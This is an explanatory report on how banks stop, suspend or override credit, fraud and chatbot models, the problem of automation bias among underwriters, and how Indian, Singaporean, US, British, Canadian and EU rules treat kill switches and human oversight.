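# Kill Switches, Human Override and Automation Bias in Bank AI

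## What banks automate, and what stopping or overriding a model means

Banks use models to decide, or to help staff decide, who gets a loan, which payments look fraudulent and what a chatbot tells customers. A model is any system that turns data into a score, forecast, recommendation, text or action that the bank then uses. Some models use artificial intelligence (AI), such as machine-learning methods that find patterns in past lending. Others are statistical scorecards, a type of model much older than AI. When a model goes wrong, a person can either switch it off or decline to follow it in a particular case.

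The research firm FT Longitude, working with the software companies SAS and Microsoft, surveyed 300 banking leaders in 31 countries. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) gives the main results. All but one of the banks used AI somewhere in credit and risk decisions, and 76% expected AI to make such decisions autonomously at scale by 2031. Yet 42% had no defined kill switch, meaning a prepared mechanism that takes a model out of use at once. The banks reported these figures themselves, and SAS, which sells risk and compliance software, has a commercial interest in showing a wide gap between banks' plans for AI and their control over it.

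### One loan application, step by step

Take an invented but ordinary case. A self-employed electrician asks her bank for £12,000 over five years.

The bank's systems first gather her application form, her credit bureau record and a year of transactions on her current account. Suppose a faulty transaction feed counts the £900 she moves in from her own savings each month as earnings, so her income appears as £3,500 a month instead of £2,600. A person could step in here by asking for a tax return, but in a fast retail process nobody is likely to do so unless a later step sends the file to a member of staff.

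A scoring model then turns the data into an estimate, say a 4% chance that she falls seriously behind within a year. In 2025 the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, held workshops with 13 banks that use AI for credit scoring or fraud detection. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) report in *AI’s impact on banking* that these banks mainly used models built from decision trees, and that none let a model go on learning once it was in use. This stability helps auditors, but it also means that a faulty model treats every similar applicant in the same wrong way until somebody intervenes. People can do little while the model calculates a single score, so human influence over it comes from the developers and testers who worked on the model months earlier.

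Policy rules come next. These are fixed, written conditions, such as a minimum age, no current bankruptcy, and debt repayments of no more than 35% of income. The electrician already repays £700 a month, and the new loan would add £270. The total of £970 is 28% of the income recorded on the system but 37% of her real income, so she passes a test she should fail. People set these rules and can grant exceptions, but someone has to know that one is warranted.

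It is not always clear whether such rules count as part of "the model". The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and deterministic rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) first took a broader view, and the June 2026 draft of its *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026) treated even a loan-pricing spreadsheet as a model if its output set a customer's rate. The final version, according to Mint's *RBI makes bank boards accountable for AI model risks, allows more flexibility*, excludes purely rule-based systems but still expects banks to govern the ones that matter to their business. If a kill switch covers only what the bank lists as a model, the rules and the pricing grid may keep running after the score is shut off, with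 an empty field where the score used to be.

The score, rules and price combine into a recommendation to approve the application at a given rate, decline it, or refer it to a person. The bank chooses how wide the "refer" band is, which determines how many applicants staff see.

If the file does reach an underwriter, the employee who assesses loans, the next step is the sign-off, which makes the model's recommendation the bank's decision. The underwriter can approve the recommendation, replace it or ask for more evidence. Most people mean this step when they speak of human oversight, but many borrowers' applications never go through it. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) notes that AI models support human decisions in credit scoring, except for small retail loans, where banks often automate the decision. An application for £12,000 could be decided automatically or go to an underwriter.

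Finally, the bank sends the electrician a letter offering or refusing the loan. She can complain or ask for a review, and a person can then reopen the case. By then she may have spent the money or, if the bank refused her, borrowed elsewhere on worse terms.

### The other decisions at stake

*Regulating AI in the financial sector*, by Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues, singles out underwriting, customer-support chatbots and fraud detection as the uses of AI most worth attention. A person has far less time to act in the last two than in loan underwriting. A fraud model scores a card payment while the customer stands at the till. At the banks in the ECB workshops, the model raises an alert and an investigator follows it up, but if the system blocks the payment in the meantime, the block has already affected the customer by the time the investigator reviews it.

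A chatbot's answer takes effect as soon as the customer reads it, but a bank can arrange a way for the customer to move from the chatbot to a person. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) describes one arrangement that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) praised, in which the firm keeps a live list of signs of vulnerability and the chatbot uses it to flag customers who may need a human adviser.

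Credit limit changes and account closures fall somewhere in between. A model that lowers limits overnight across a card portfolio can affect thousands of people before anyone reviews a case. Banks usually have time to review a closure beforehand, but a closure is hard to undo for a customer who receives wages and pays rent through the account.

### Override, suspension and deactivation

Public discussion tends to use "kill switch" for several different powers. Business Today's *RBI wants banks to have an AI ‘kill switch’*, for example, describes a single arrangement that would let a bank override, suspend or deactivate any model. These are separate acts, and a bank can be good at one but unable to do another. The table shows who would typically hold each power, though banks divide them differently.

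| Act | What it stops | Who does it | The way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | One output. The underwriter declines the electrician although the model recommended approval. | The person who signs off the case, or a senior colleague above a set amount | A new decision on the same case. The model runs on throughout. |
| Suspension | Every output for a time, or only those for one product or customer group | A manager or duty team with standing authority, sometimes an automatic control | The bank restores the model once it has found and dealt with the fault. |
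| Deactivation | Every output, with no return date | A senior manager or committee with power over model approvals | Fresh approval, normally after fresh testing |

A kill switch suspends or deactivates a model, which does not correct a single wrong loan decision. An underwriter can override that decision, but case-by-case overrides are no help when the model is wrong about several thousand applicants at once. Suspending, deactivating or overriding a model also does not undo its earlier decisions, so letters sent last week stand until somebody finds the affected customers and reopens their cases.

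When a model is overridden or suspended, someone or something else must make the decision. The underwriter decides after an override, while a fallback takes over after a suspension. The fallback may be an older scorecard, fixed rules or staff working by hand. Without one, the service stops when the model does. Some members of an industry discussion group raised this concern in the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), questioning whether a kill switch could accidentally disrupt critical functions.

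How strictly a bank applies all this to a given model depends on its model risk management, the process for listing models, testing them before use, monitoring them afterwards and retiring them. Model risk is the risk of harm from decisions based on a model's output. The RBI's draft attributes it to errors in the model, use for the wrong purpose, and models becoming less suitable as conditions change. The Federal Reserve adds that a sound and accurate model can still carry high risk if people misuse it. Banks can't examine every model with equal care, so they sort models into risk tiers by how much harm each could do. A model that scores every personal loan belongs in the top tier, unlike one that sorts internal mail. The RBI's draft bases the tier on how much the model matters to the business and its customers and how hard it is to understand, and for AI also on how far decisions rest on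 the output alone. It warns against letting one factor offset another, so that a simple model with a large effect on customers isn't placed in a low tier. The tier then determines how deeply the bank tests the model, who must approve it, how closely staff monitor it and how carefully the bank plans for operating without it.

### In the loop and on the loop

A human is "in the loop" when no model output takes effect until a person approves it, as when an underwriter signs off a loan. A human is "on the loop" when the model acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. For example, a fraud manager may watch the rate of blocked payments and be able to loosen the settings or turn the model off.

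*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) matches these arrangements to risk, with a person in the loop for high- and medium-risk systems and a person on the loop for low-risk ones. It adds a third term, human in command, for people having ultimate authority over what a system is for. The paper gives financial fraud detection as an example of work suited to a person on the loop. This example shows the limits of the scheme, because fraud detection is placed there for its speed, and the harm from a wrongly blocked payment is not obviously low for someone who then cannot pay for a train home.

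The ECB found that its 13 banks used "human in the loop" to mean different things, in some cases just explaining a credit decision to a customer who asked. In fraud detection, some banks involved a human only afterwards, for instance when a client complained. Neither practice puts a human in the loop as defined above, and handling complaints hardly counts as monitoring either. Thirteen banks are a small sample, and Singh and colleagues themselves warn against generalising from it. But readers who see "human in the loop" in a bank's policy have reason to ask what the human does and at which step.

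AI agents, which use tools, data and accounts to plan and carry out steps by themselves, make the question more pressing because one task may involve dozens of small actions. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has cast doubt on relying on a human in the loop for all of them. So far, British firms mostly keep agents in an advisory role. In the Bank of England and FCA survey of October 2026, 80% of the firms that answered in full had deployed agents, but Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) puts the share with broadly autonomous agents at 2%. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the detailed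 findings come from 105 firms and do not describe the whole sector.

That caution among British firms contrasts with the 76% of banks worldwide that expect autonomous credit and risk decisions by 2031. The difference may arise partly because the two surveys asked about different things. A conventional scoring model that approves small loans with nobody watching is autonomous from the borrower's point of view, but it is not an agent.

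### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output, or to overlook what the system missed, without weighing other evidence. The electrician's bank can show both forms of this bias.

An omission error happens when a person misses a problem because the model did not flag it. Suppose the system recommends approving the applicant's loan. The bank statements in her file clearly show £900 transfers from her own savings, but the underwriter sees a green recommendation with no warnings, misses the transfers and signs.

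A commission error happens when the model gives wrong advice and the person follows it despite contrary evidence. Say the next applicant shares a name and date of birth with a man who defaulted on a car loan, and the credit bureau has mixed up their records. The model recommends a refusal. The file contains a letter from the bureau admitting the mistake, but the underwriter refuses the loan because the score is poor.

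An underwriter can agree with a model often without being biased toward it. If the model is right 95 times in 100, a careful underwriter will agree with it about 95 times in 100, and one who overrides it more often may be making the decisions worse. An underwriter is biased if the other evidence had no chance of changing their answer. Careful and biased underwriters leave the same entry in the sign-off log, so the log can't be used to tell them apart.

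### Why a shutdown and a reviewer need each other

Suppose underwriters at two banks each review 1,000 recommendations a week, of which 50 are normally wrong. Then the transaction feed breaks, and 200 are wrong. Underwriters at the first bank catch 60% of errors, so their corrections rise from 30 a week to 120, and somebody will ask why. Underwriters at the second catch 4%, so their corrections rise from two to eight. That increase is easy to attribute to a busy week, so the second bank has no apparent reason to use its kill switch, even if it has the same one as the first.

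Banks have other sources of warning besides reviewers, but these also have gaps. A bank can learn from missed repayments that a model approved the wrong people, but only after months, and it can't learn whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. Complaints come mostly from people who were refused loans, and seldom from people who borrowed more than they could afford. Automatic monitoring is the strongest alternative. For example, a sudden rise in recorded incomes would appear on a dashboard without anyone opening a file. Monitoring is better at detecting faults that shift the averages than faults that affect a few unusual customers. It is also far from standard, since only 19% of the banks in the FT Longitude survey monitored in real time whether their models were drifting away from the conditions they were built for.

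The ability to stop an AI agent may be easier to build than the ability to monitor it. EY (2026) surveyed 1,754 business and government leaders across many sectors and found that 65% said they could immediately halt an agent or revoke its access, while 52% had live monitoring on most or all of their agents. The two questions differ in scope, so the gap between the figures means little by itself. But an organisation that can halt an agent and does not monitor it has to learn of a fault some other way.

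Human override also depends on someone being able to stop the model. An underwriter who spots the savings transfers can decline the electrician's loan, but the feed will keep misreading every other customer who moves money between accounts, including those whose small loans no person reviews. She needs to be able to report the problem to someone with the authority to suspend the model. Once the model is off, the underwriters may well have to make the decisions by hand. If they have spent three years accepting the model's recommendations, the bank is relying on a skill they have rarely practised. Few of the 13 banks in the ECB workshops had explicit fallback procedures for a failure of their AI.

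## What financial supervisors ask banks to have in place

Few financial supervisors explicitly tell banks to build a kill switch. The Reserve Bank of India comes closest. Its draft guidance on model risk, published in June 2026, listed kill switches among the safeguards for AI, and the looser final version of 3 December kept them. Singapore's guidelines of October 2026 deal with suspending AI that a bank buys from another company. US guidance of April 2026 does not cover AI agents or generative AI.

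Nearly all of this is guidance, which describes what the supervisor expects to find. A bank that does something else should be ready to justify it at the next inspection. Laws such as the EU AI Act and data protection law, by contrast, bind a bank whether or not its supervisor takes an interest. The practical difference can be smaller than it sounds, because the bank will need the same supervisor's goodwill on other matters.

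### India's draft of June 2026

According to the Reserve Bank of India's *RBI issues draft ‘Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management’* (2026), the press release that accompanied the draft, the RBI proposed principles for credit models in August 2024, and a committee on the responsible use of AI reported a year later. By June 2026 the RBI had widened the scope to every model a lender uses, and it gave the public a month to comment. The draft would apply to co-operative banks, non-bank lenders and credit bureaus as well as commercial banks.

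Most of the draft applied to all models, but the kill switch was in a part that applied only to AI, in paragraphs 60 to 63 on human oversight.

In paragraph 60, the RBI called for robust human oversight of AI models, including those that make decisions automatically, and set three minimum safeguards. One was keeping people in command, which a bank could do with either a human in the loop or a human on the loop. A bank could therefore go on approving small loans automatically as long as somebody monitored the model and could step in. Kandikatla and Radeljić, by contrast, treat human in command as a separate arrangement from the other two.

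Another safeguard was "override, suspension, or deactivation mechanisms, including kill-switch arrangements". Read literally, the "or" lets a bank comply by giving underwriters the power to decline one loan at a time, which would do nothing about a broken transaction feed. The mention of kill switches makes that reading hard to defend for a model that decides thousands of cases unattended, but it is easier to defend for a model whose every recommendation goes to an underwriter. Even then, underwriters who catch only 4% of errors, like those at the second bank in the earlier example, would give customers very little protection.

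The RBI did not set a time limit for a shutdown or specify who should have the authority to order one, whether banks should rehearse it, or what conditions should prompt it. Paragraph 14, which covered all models, came closest to setting a trigger. If a model's assessed risk exceeds the bank's risk appetite (the amount of risk its board has agreed to accept), the bank should act in good time, for instance by restricting or retiring the model, and report to the board's risk committee. This suits a model whose predictions have been getting worse for months, but it helps less when a data feed suddenly breaks, because the damage may be done before anyone reassesses the model's risk.

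The remaining safeguard in paragraph 60 was a periodic review, in which people check the model's outputs and the decisions based on them for anomalies. The review comes after the decision, so it can't stop the electrician from getting a loan she can't afford. But for loans that a model approves by itself, it may be the only time anyone at the bank looks at the file.

### What the draft expected of reviewers

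In paragraph 61, on the weaknesses of human overseers, the RBI wanted banks to "consider risks arising from automation bias, over reliance on model outputs and decision fatigue". Decision fatigue is the decline in people's judgement as they make one decision after another. It can make automation bias worse, because agreeing with the model is usually the least tiring option.

A supervisor helps by naming these risks, because an inspector can then ask what the bank has done about them. But a bank that is only asked to "consider" the risks could comply by adding a few lines to a policy document, without changing how underwriters work.

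Under paragraph 62, overseers should have enough expertise, and understand the model well enough, to challenge its outputs, override them or raise concerns with someone more senior. This requires authority as well as knowledge. An underwriter who understands the scorecard may still be unable to challenge it if her manager counts every override against her. Even with full authority to override, she may miss an error if she doesn't know that the model can mistake savings transfers for earnings.

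Under paragraph 63, banks should periodically review how well their oversight is working and strengthen it based on experience. The RBI listed decisions, interventions, overrides, incidents and near misses as things to review. A near miss is an error caught before it does harm, as when the underwriter spots the electrician's savings transfers and declines the loan. The bank can learn from it only if she records why she disagreed with the model, because nobody could tell from the word "declined" that the transaction feed needs attention.

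This list has a gap, or at least an ambiguity. Overrides, interventions, incidents and near misses all involve somebody noticing a problem, but automation bias mostly produces errors that nobody notices. At the second bank, underwriters correct eight of the 200 wrong recommendations in a week. A review of overrides would look at those eight, find that the underwriters had done well, and miss the other 192. Those are "decisions" too, so a strict reading of paragraph 63 could include them. The periodic review of outputs in paragraph 60 could also find them, if the reviewers judge a sample of cases afresh instead of checking that each file has a signature.

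The draft's most practical idea for reviewers appeared in its paragraphs on explaining a model. Where a bank can't fully explain how an AI model reaches its outputs, the RBI wanted compensating controls, including ways to verify and corroborate an output before the bank uses it. Corroboration requires evidence from outside the model. An underwriter who can't tell why the electrician's score is good can still compare the £3,500 income on her screen with a tax return. The RBI also suggested confidence scores, which could help her see which outputs are least certain. It did not present either measure as a remedy for automation bias, but asking for corroboration addresses that bias more directly than asking banks to consider it.

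### Fallbacks, customers and outside suppliers

Under paragraph 43, the RBI wanted banks to include models in their business continuity plans, which keep a bank running through floods, power cuts and computer failures. The plans should cover models that are unavailable, have failed or have started to perform badly, and should include fallbacks such as manual work, a substitute or a backup. Continuity planners normally worry about systems that stop, but a credit model can keep producing scores after they have become unreliable.

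This paragraph of the draft applied to all models, so a bank using a plain statistical scorecard would have needed a fallback for it. The draft did not specifically require a kill switch.

Other paragraphs covered things a bank would need during a shutdown, though the RBI did not include them for that purpose. Each entry in the bank's model inventory should show which models feed into that model and which rely on its output. Without this, a manager who suspends the income model may not realise that the pricing model uses its figures. The bank should also tell everyone affected when it retires a model. The draft also allowed for a retired model to serve as a backup, since the period for keeping its records would begin only when it stopped being one.

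The draft was less clear about switching a model back on. It had no separate procedure for restoring a suspended model, only one for changes. Under that procedure, a bank should assess the impact of any change beforehand, be able to recover if the change fails, and repeat validation and approval if the change is material. Validation is an independent check that the model is sound and suits its purpose. Each bank would decide which changes count as material. Repairing the transaction feed might not count, since the score itself stays the same, and then the model could return without an independent check. A bank could close this gap by classing any repair that follows a suspension as material.

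Under paragraph 59, banks should tell customers when they are dealing with an AI system, warn them about its limitations and let them switch to human assistance if they ask. The arrangement that the FCA praised in Britain goes further, because the chatbot flags people who show signs of vulnerability without waiting for them to ask. Human assistance also need not include the power to change a decision, so an employee who could explain the electrician's refusal but not reverse it might well satisfy paragraph 59. To get the decision changed, the electrician would have to use the bank's complaints process, which the RBI said should cover grievances about models that deal with customers.

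Under the RBI's draft, banks were as accountable for models from outside suppliers as for models they built themselves. The RBI said banks should validate these models themselves, whatever assurances the supplier gives, and should write into the contract access to basic technical documents, audit rights, and arrangements for continuity and exit. It did not list a right to suspend the service at short notice or to be told about changes in advance, though it warned elsewhere in the draft that a supplier's updates can alter how a model behaves. After an update to a credit model, a bank may want to return to the previous version, which only the supplier may be able to provide.

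### What the final guidance kept and loosened

The final guidance of 3 December 2026 contains fewer instructions than the draft. Mint reports that a board-approved policy replaces the draft's standard framework, and that each institution can adapt the principles to its size, complexity and the risk of its models. The RBI described the document as "in the nature of Guidance" and set no date by which banks must follow it. Under the draft, the RBI's binding rules, which it calls Directions, already prevailed over the guidance wherever the two conflicted.

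Under the RBI's final position, according to Mint, institutions still need human oversight of AI models, including those that decide automatically, with checks at every stage, regular reviews of outputs, and the ability to override a model or shut it down through a kill switch. They also need measures to prevent employees from relying blindly on AI. If Mint's paraphrase is accurate, the final position on automation bias is firmer than the draft's, because banks would have to act against blind reliance rather than only consider it. This reading is tentative because it depends on one verb in a newspaper's summary.

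The RBI refused to set a uniform standard for kill switches or human oversight, although some commenters had asked for one. There is a reasonable case for this, since a small co-operative bank with one bought-in scorecard and a national lender with several hundred models need different controls, and a single template would probably suit neither. But without a standard, two banks can both report having a kill switch when one can suspend a model for a single product within minutes and the other can only phone its supplier. Inspectors have no common way to compare these controls, and banks have no specification to build to.

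Some of the other concessions make a working kill switch more important. Banks may now deploy a model before validating it in exceptional circumstances, with suitable controls and approvals. When they can't get information about a supplier's model, they may also adjust their checks on the supplier and the terms of the contract. *RBI eases third-party model validation norms, sets additional AI safeguards* (Kumari, 2026) describes the alternative tests they can use: comparing outputs with set benchmarks, testing past predictions against what later happened, and checking whether outputs stay stable. These tests can show that a model is going wrong without showing why. A bank in that position can't itself repair the model, so its main protection is being able to stop using it.

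Foreign banks may rely on a policy written at their head office if it is at least as strict as the RBI's guidance, but Mint reports that local managers remain accountable for what the models do in India. That arrangement works badly if only people in London or New York can suspend the model, because it may be the middle of the night there when someone in Mumbai notices a fault. A foreign bank would do well to decide in advance whether its Indian managers can suspend the model on their own.

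The narrower definition of a model should make little difference to shutdowns, since banks must still govern the rule-based systems that matter to them. The RBI also relaxed the record-keeping requirements. Inventories no longer have to include models under development, and institutions can set their own retention periods instead of following the ten years in the draft. This could matter for automation bias, because the effects of a bad lending decision can take years to appear, and a bank that has discarded a retired model's records can't go back to check whether its reviewers should have caught the problem.

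The final text is stricter than the draft on AI agents. The draft mentioned generative AI and told banks to consider a model's autonomy, but it had no separate provision for systems that act on their own. Kumari reports that the final text has extra safeguards, including human oversight and verification of outputs, for AI that can generate content, use tools and data independently, or start and carry out actions. Verifying a chatbot's draft reply before a customer reads it is fairly easy, but verification is harder to apply to an agent that makes a payment, because the payment is itself the output and a later check can't stop it. For irreversible actions, the requirement makes most sense if a human checks the action before the agent takes it.

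Press reports disagree about who approves the riskiest models. Kumari says a committee of senior managers does, while EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026) says the board's risk committee does. Kumari is probably right, because the board committee had this role in the June draft and the EconoTimes article follows that draft closely elsewhere. For example, it describes a board-approved "framework", whereas Mint and Kumari both say the final text has a policy. The article also says the guidance covers decision fatigue, but this is weak evidence that the final text kept those words, since the article may have taken them from the draft.

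Who approves high-risk models affects how a bank plans a shutdown, because the same people will normally also have to approve the return of a model the bank has deactivated. A managers' committee can meet at shorter notice than a board committee. If the bank must wait weeks for a meeting, it needs a fallback that can run for that long.

### Singapore

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued its guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, they grew out of a consultation that ran from November 2025 to January 2026. Between the consultation and the final guidelines, MAS published a handbook with case studies, developed with a consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other firms. The guidelines apply to every financial institution and every form of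 AI, including generative AI and AI agents.

Institutions can phase them in. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* gives 7 October 2027 as the date for Sections 3 and 4, and 7 October 2028 for Sections 5 and 6. What this means in practice is clearer from The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*. By the first date an institution must have its governance in place, an inventory of its AI and the ability to assess the risks. By the second it must be able to test and monitor its systems rigorously and keep strict human control over them, with the skilled staff and the technology to do so. (The Straits Times puts the second date at 8 October, but Digital Policy Alert agrees with The Business Times on the 7th.)

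This order makes sense because a bank can't decide which systems need a reviewer or a kill switch until it knows which systems it has and what harm they could do. But it puts human oversight last. A bank could run an AI credit model until October 2028 without yet meeting MAS's expectations on who checks it, and MAS couldn't object under these guidelines.

The inventory will still help with shutdowns. It should record each system's approved uses, the data behind it and the people accountable for it. Anyone who discovers a fault will then know whom to call, although the people accountable for a model may not have the authority or the technical means to suspend it.

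How much control a system needs depends on what happens if it performs badly and how much autonomy it has. The Straits Times reports that basic policies, such as a ban on entering confidential data, are enough for tools that proofread emails or summarise internal meetings. AI that makes credit decisions needs closer scrutiny and stronger controls, with particular attention to people it might unfairly deny a loan. MAS did not require a dedicated AI committee where existing structures give adequate oversight.

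MAS listed human oversight as one of its controls, alongside testing, monitoring and change management. Mondaq's *Navigating AI risk management in financial institutions in Singapore* reports that, under the consultation version, oversight should take account of automation bias and decision fatigue, and institutions should document interventions. The RBI's draft of June 2026 named the same two risks, so by then two Asian supervisors had recognised that human oversight is not enough by itself. Documenting interventions would also help banks, because they need a record of when staff stepped in to work out how often they should have.

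MAS was most specific about stopping a model when the AI comes from an outside supplier. Institutions remain accountable for such AI. In The Business Times' paraphrase, they should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service if they can't bring its risks within their risk appetite. Before adopting such a tool, they should also consider its transparency and explainability, and contingency plans in case it behaves unexpectedly.

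MAS described a considered decision about a supplier, which a bank reaches after trying to reduce the risk in other ways. Such a decision might take weeks. A kill switch, as most people picture it, is for emergencies, such as a chatbot that starts quoting the wrong interest rate to everyone who asks. In both cases, the bank needs something else that can do the supplier's work. Limiting the use of a supplier is also a useful option. A bank could, for example, keep a supplier's model for existing customers but stop using it for new applicants.

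MAS guidelines are not law, and failing to follow one is not an offence, but MAS can consider it when judging how risky an institution is. MAS plans to consult again in 2027 on what additional guidance would be useful for AI agents.

### The United States

On 17 April 2026, three US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued new guidance on model risk, known as SR 26-2 after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. According to My Daily Executive's blog post *SR 26-2 Is Here* (2026), the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI. It replaces SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance that shaped how banks around the world manage models, and is aimed mainly at institutions with more than $30 billion in assets, though smaller ones with complex models should consider its principles.

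So a machine-learning model that scores the electrician's application is still covered, as long as the bank is large enough. A chatbot that gives her wrong information about the loan is not covered, and neither is an agent that reads her bank statements and prepares a recommendation. The RBI did nearly the opposite between June and December 2026, when it added safeguards for those systems. The American exclusion leaves banks with less guidance on the systems they understand least, but there is an argument for it. Supervisors wrote the existing validation methods for models that give the same answer to the same data, and those methods fit a text generator poorly. Rules that banks can't sensibly apply tend to produce paperwork.

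Despite the exclusion, a bank must still operate safely and soundly and obey consumer law, whatever technology it uses. An examiner (a US bank inspector) can ask how the bank would stop a chatbot or an agent. A bank with no answer would make a poor impression, but it would not be violating SR 26-2, which does not require a kill switch. The agencies also confirmed by regulation in 2021 that supervisory guidance does not have the force of law.

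SR 11-7, the older American guidance, told banks to analyse cases in which staff overrode a model's output. If overrides are frequent, or consistently give better results than the model, the model probably needs rebuilding. SR 11-7 treats overrides as evidence about the model, whereas the RBI's paragraph 63 treats them as evidence about the people overseeing it. A bank needs to read them both ways, which is hard. If underwriters almost entirely stop overriding a scorecard, for example, SR 11-7's reasoning suggests that the scorecard is working well, but the underwriters could equally have stopped checking its output.

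### Britain and Canada

British and Canadian bank supervisors treat stopping a model as part of ordinary model management. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has applied its supervisory statement SS1/23 since May 2024. It covers banks with permission to calculate their required capital using their own models. When testing uncovers serious deficiencies in a model, the bank should consider restricting it, which can mean barring it from particular uses. In this report's terms, that is a partial suspension, although a test result triggers it rather than an alarm.

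Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions will apply its Guideline E-23 from 1 May 2027. The guideline covers both AI and conventional models, and it requires institutions to manage decommissioning as a stage of a model's life. A bank that retires models in an orderly way will know which systems depend on them, which helps in an emergency. But orderly retirement takes planning, and a bank has no time to plan when it suspends a model because of a sudden fault.

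### The texts side by side

The table compares the Indian, Singaporean and US texts. None of the four is binding law.

| Text | Legal force | Date | On stopping or overriding a model | On automation bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, draft guidance (RBI) | Draft for comment, since replaced | 24 June 2026 | Override, suspension or deactivation mechanisms for AI, including kill switches; fallbacks for all models | Banks should consider automation bias, over-reliance and decision fatigue |
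| India, final guidance (Mint) | Guidance that banks adapt to their size and risks | 3 December 2026, with no deadline for adoption | Ability to override or shut down AI models through kill switches, with no uniform standard | Measures to prevent blind reliance by employees |
| Singapore, guidelines (The Business Times; consultation version, Mondaq) | Guidelines that MAS can weigh when it assesses an institution | Issued 7 October 2026; in phases from October 2027 and October 2028 | Institutions should consider limiting, suspending or replacing third-party AI whose risks remain too high | Automation bias and decision fatigue, in the consultation version |
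| United States, SR 26-2 (My Daily Executive) | Supervisory guidance | 17 April 2026 | No kill-switch mandate; generative and agentic AI out of scope | A general warning that people can misuse a sound model |

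## European and British law on credit scoring and human decisions

Regulators can fine a bank that breaks the EU AI Act or data protection law, which gives these laws more force than supervisory guidance. The AI Act requires the companies that build and use a credit scoring system to arrange for people to oversee it. Data protection law gives a customer rights if no person really made the decision about her loan. A bank can therefore comply with the AI Act and still break data protection law.

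Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. When it left the EU it kept the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, but Parliament rewrote the part on automated decisions in 2025.

### Why credit scoring is high-risk

The AI Act, passed in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and imposes its heaviest duties on a longer list of high-risk uses. Point 5(b) of Annex III includes AI systems meant to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score. The legislators reasoned that a score can determine whether someone gets a loan, a home, electricity or a phone contract, and that a model may repeat past discrimination. Because a natural person is a human being rather than a company, the Act would protect a self-employed electrician seeking a loan from an EU bank, but not a limited company asking for the same loan.

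Point 5(b) excludes systems that detect financial fraud. A model that blocks card payments is therefore not subject to the Act's rules on human oversight, even though it can leave a customer stranded. Customer-service chatbots are not listed either, unless they assess whether someone can afford a loan. An AI agent that reads bank statements and scores the applicant is high-risk, whereas the American guidance SR 26-2 does not cover agents.

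The EU AI Act may not cover plain scorecards. It applies only to AI, and guidelines that the European Commission published in February 2025 suggest that some systems built on logistic regression, the classic method behind scorecards, fall outside the definition. A bank that suspends its AI model and goes back to an old scorecard may therefore be removing its customers from the Act's protection.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, identify another way for providers to avoid the high-risk rules. Under Article 6(3), a provider can decide for itself that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only supports a human assessment, and no authority checks this before launch. They object that automation bias can make the system's output the real decision. The objection is sound, but it matters less for credit scores than for other tools, because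 the same article makes a listed system high-risk whenever it profiles people, and estimating from personal data whether someone will repay is profiling. The exemption is more likely to apply to a tool that only sorts the documents in a loan file.

### The postponement to December 2027

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The legislators explained that neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. They did not change Articles 14 and 26, which deal with human oversight.

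Some models may stay outside the rules for much longer, because the high-risk duties will apply to a system already in use on 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. The cutoff applies to the date when the first unit of that type and model went on the EU market or into use. If a supplier launches a scoring system before the cutoff and sells it unchanged to another bank in 2029, the second bank's copy would also be exempt, according to the explanation in the Omnibus.

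This gives banks a reason to launch models early and then avoid changing them. None of the 13 banks in the ECB workshops let its models learn while in use, so the models' designs change only when someone rebuilds them. It is still unclear whether a routine rebuild on fresh data counts as a significant change of design. A bank repairing a faulty model it has suspended faces the same uncertainty, and a thorough repair is more likely than a patch to bring the model under the Act.

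Since February 2025, Article 4 of the AI Act has required companies that provide or use AI to attend to their staff's AI literacy, meaning their ability to use AI with understanding. The original wording called for a sufficient level of literacy. Under the Omnibus, companies need only take measures to support its development, and don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A bank could probably comply by running a training course, even if its underwriters caught no more errors afterwards.

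### Article 14, clause by clause

Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under Article 14(3), the oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the bank to carry out, or both. The Act doesn't require a human in the loop for credit, so a bank can keep approving small loans automatically if a person on the loop can oversee the system effectively.

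Paragraph 4 lists what the overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

Clause (a) requires that overseers be able to understand what the system can and can't do, and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. An underwriter looking at the electrician's file needs to know how the transaction feed can go wrong, which she couldn't learn from an overall accuracy figure in a manual.

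Clause (b) concerns awareness of automation bias, particularly in systems that produce recommendations for people to decide on, as in most credit underwriting. As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, no earlier EU provision had named a cognitive bias. The legislators named no others, including algorithm aversion, which is people's tendency to distrust an algorithm that is more accurate than they are. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the legislators may have chosen to tolerate reviewers who wrongly reject a model's advice more than those who wrongly accept it. In lending, that tolerance can harm applicants, because an underwriter who overturns a correct approval denies credit to somebody who would have repaid.

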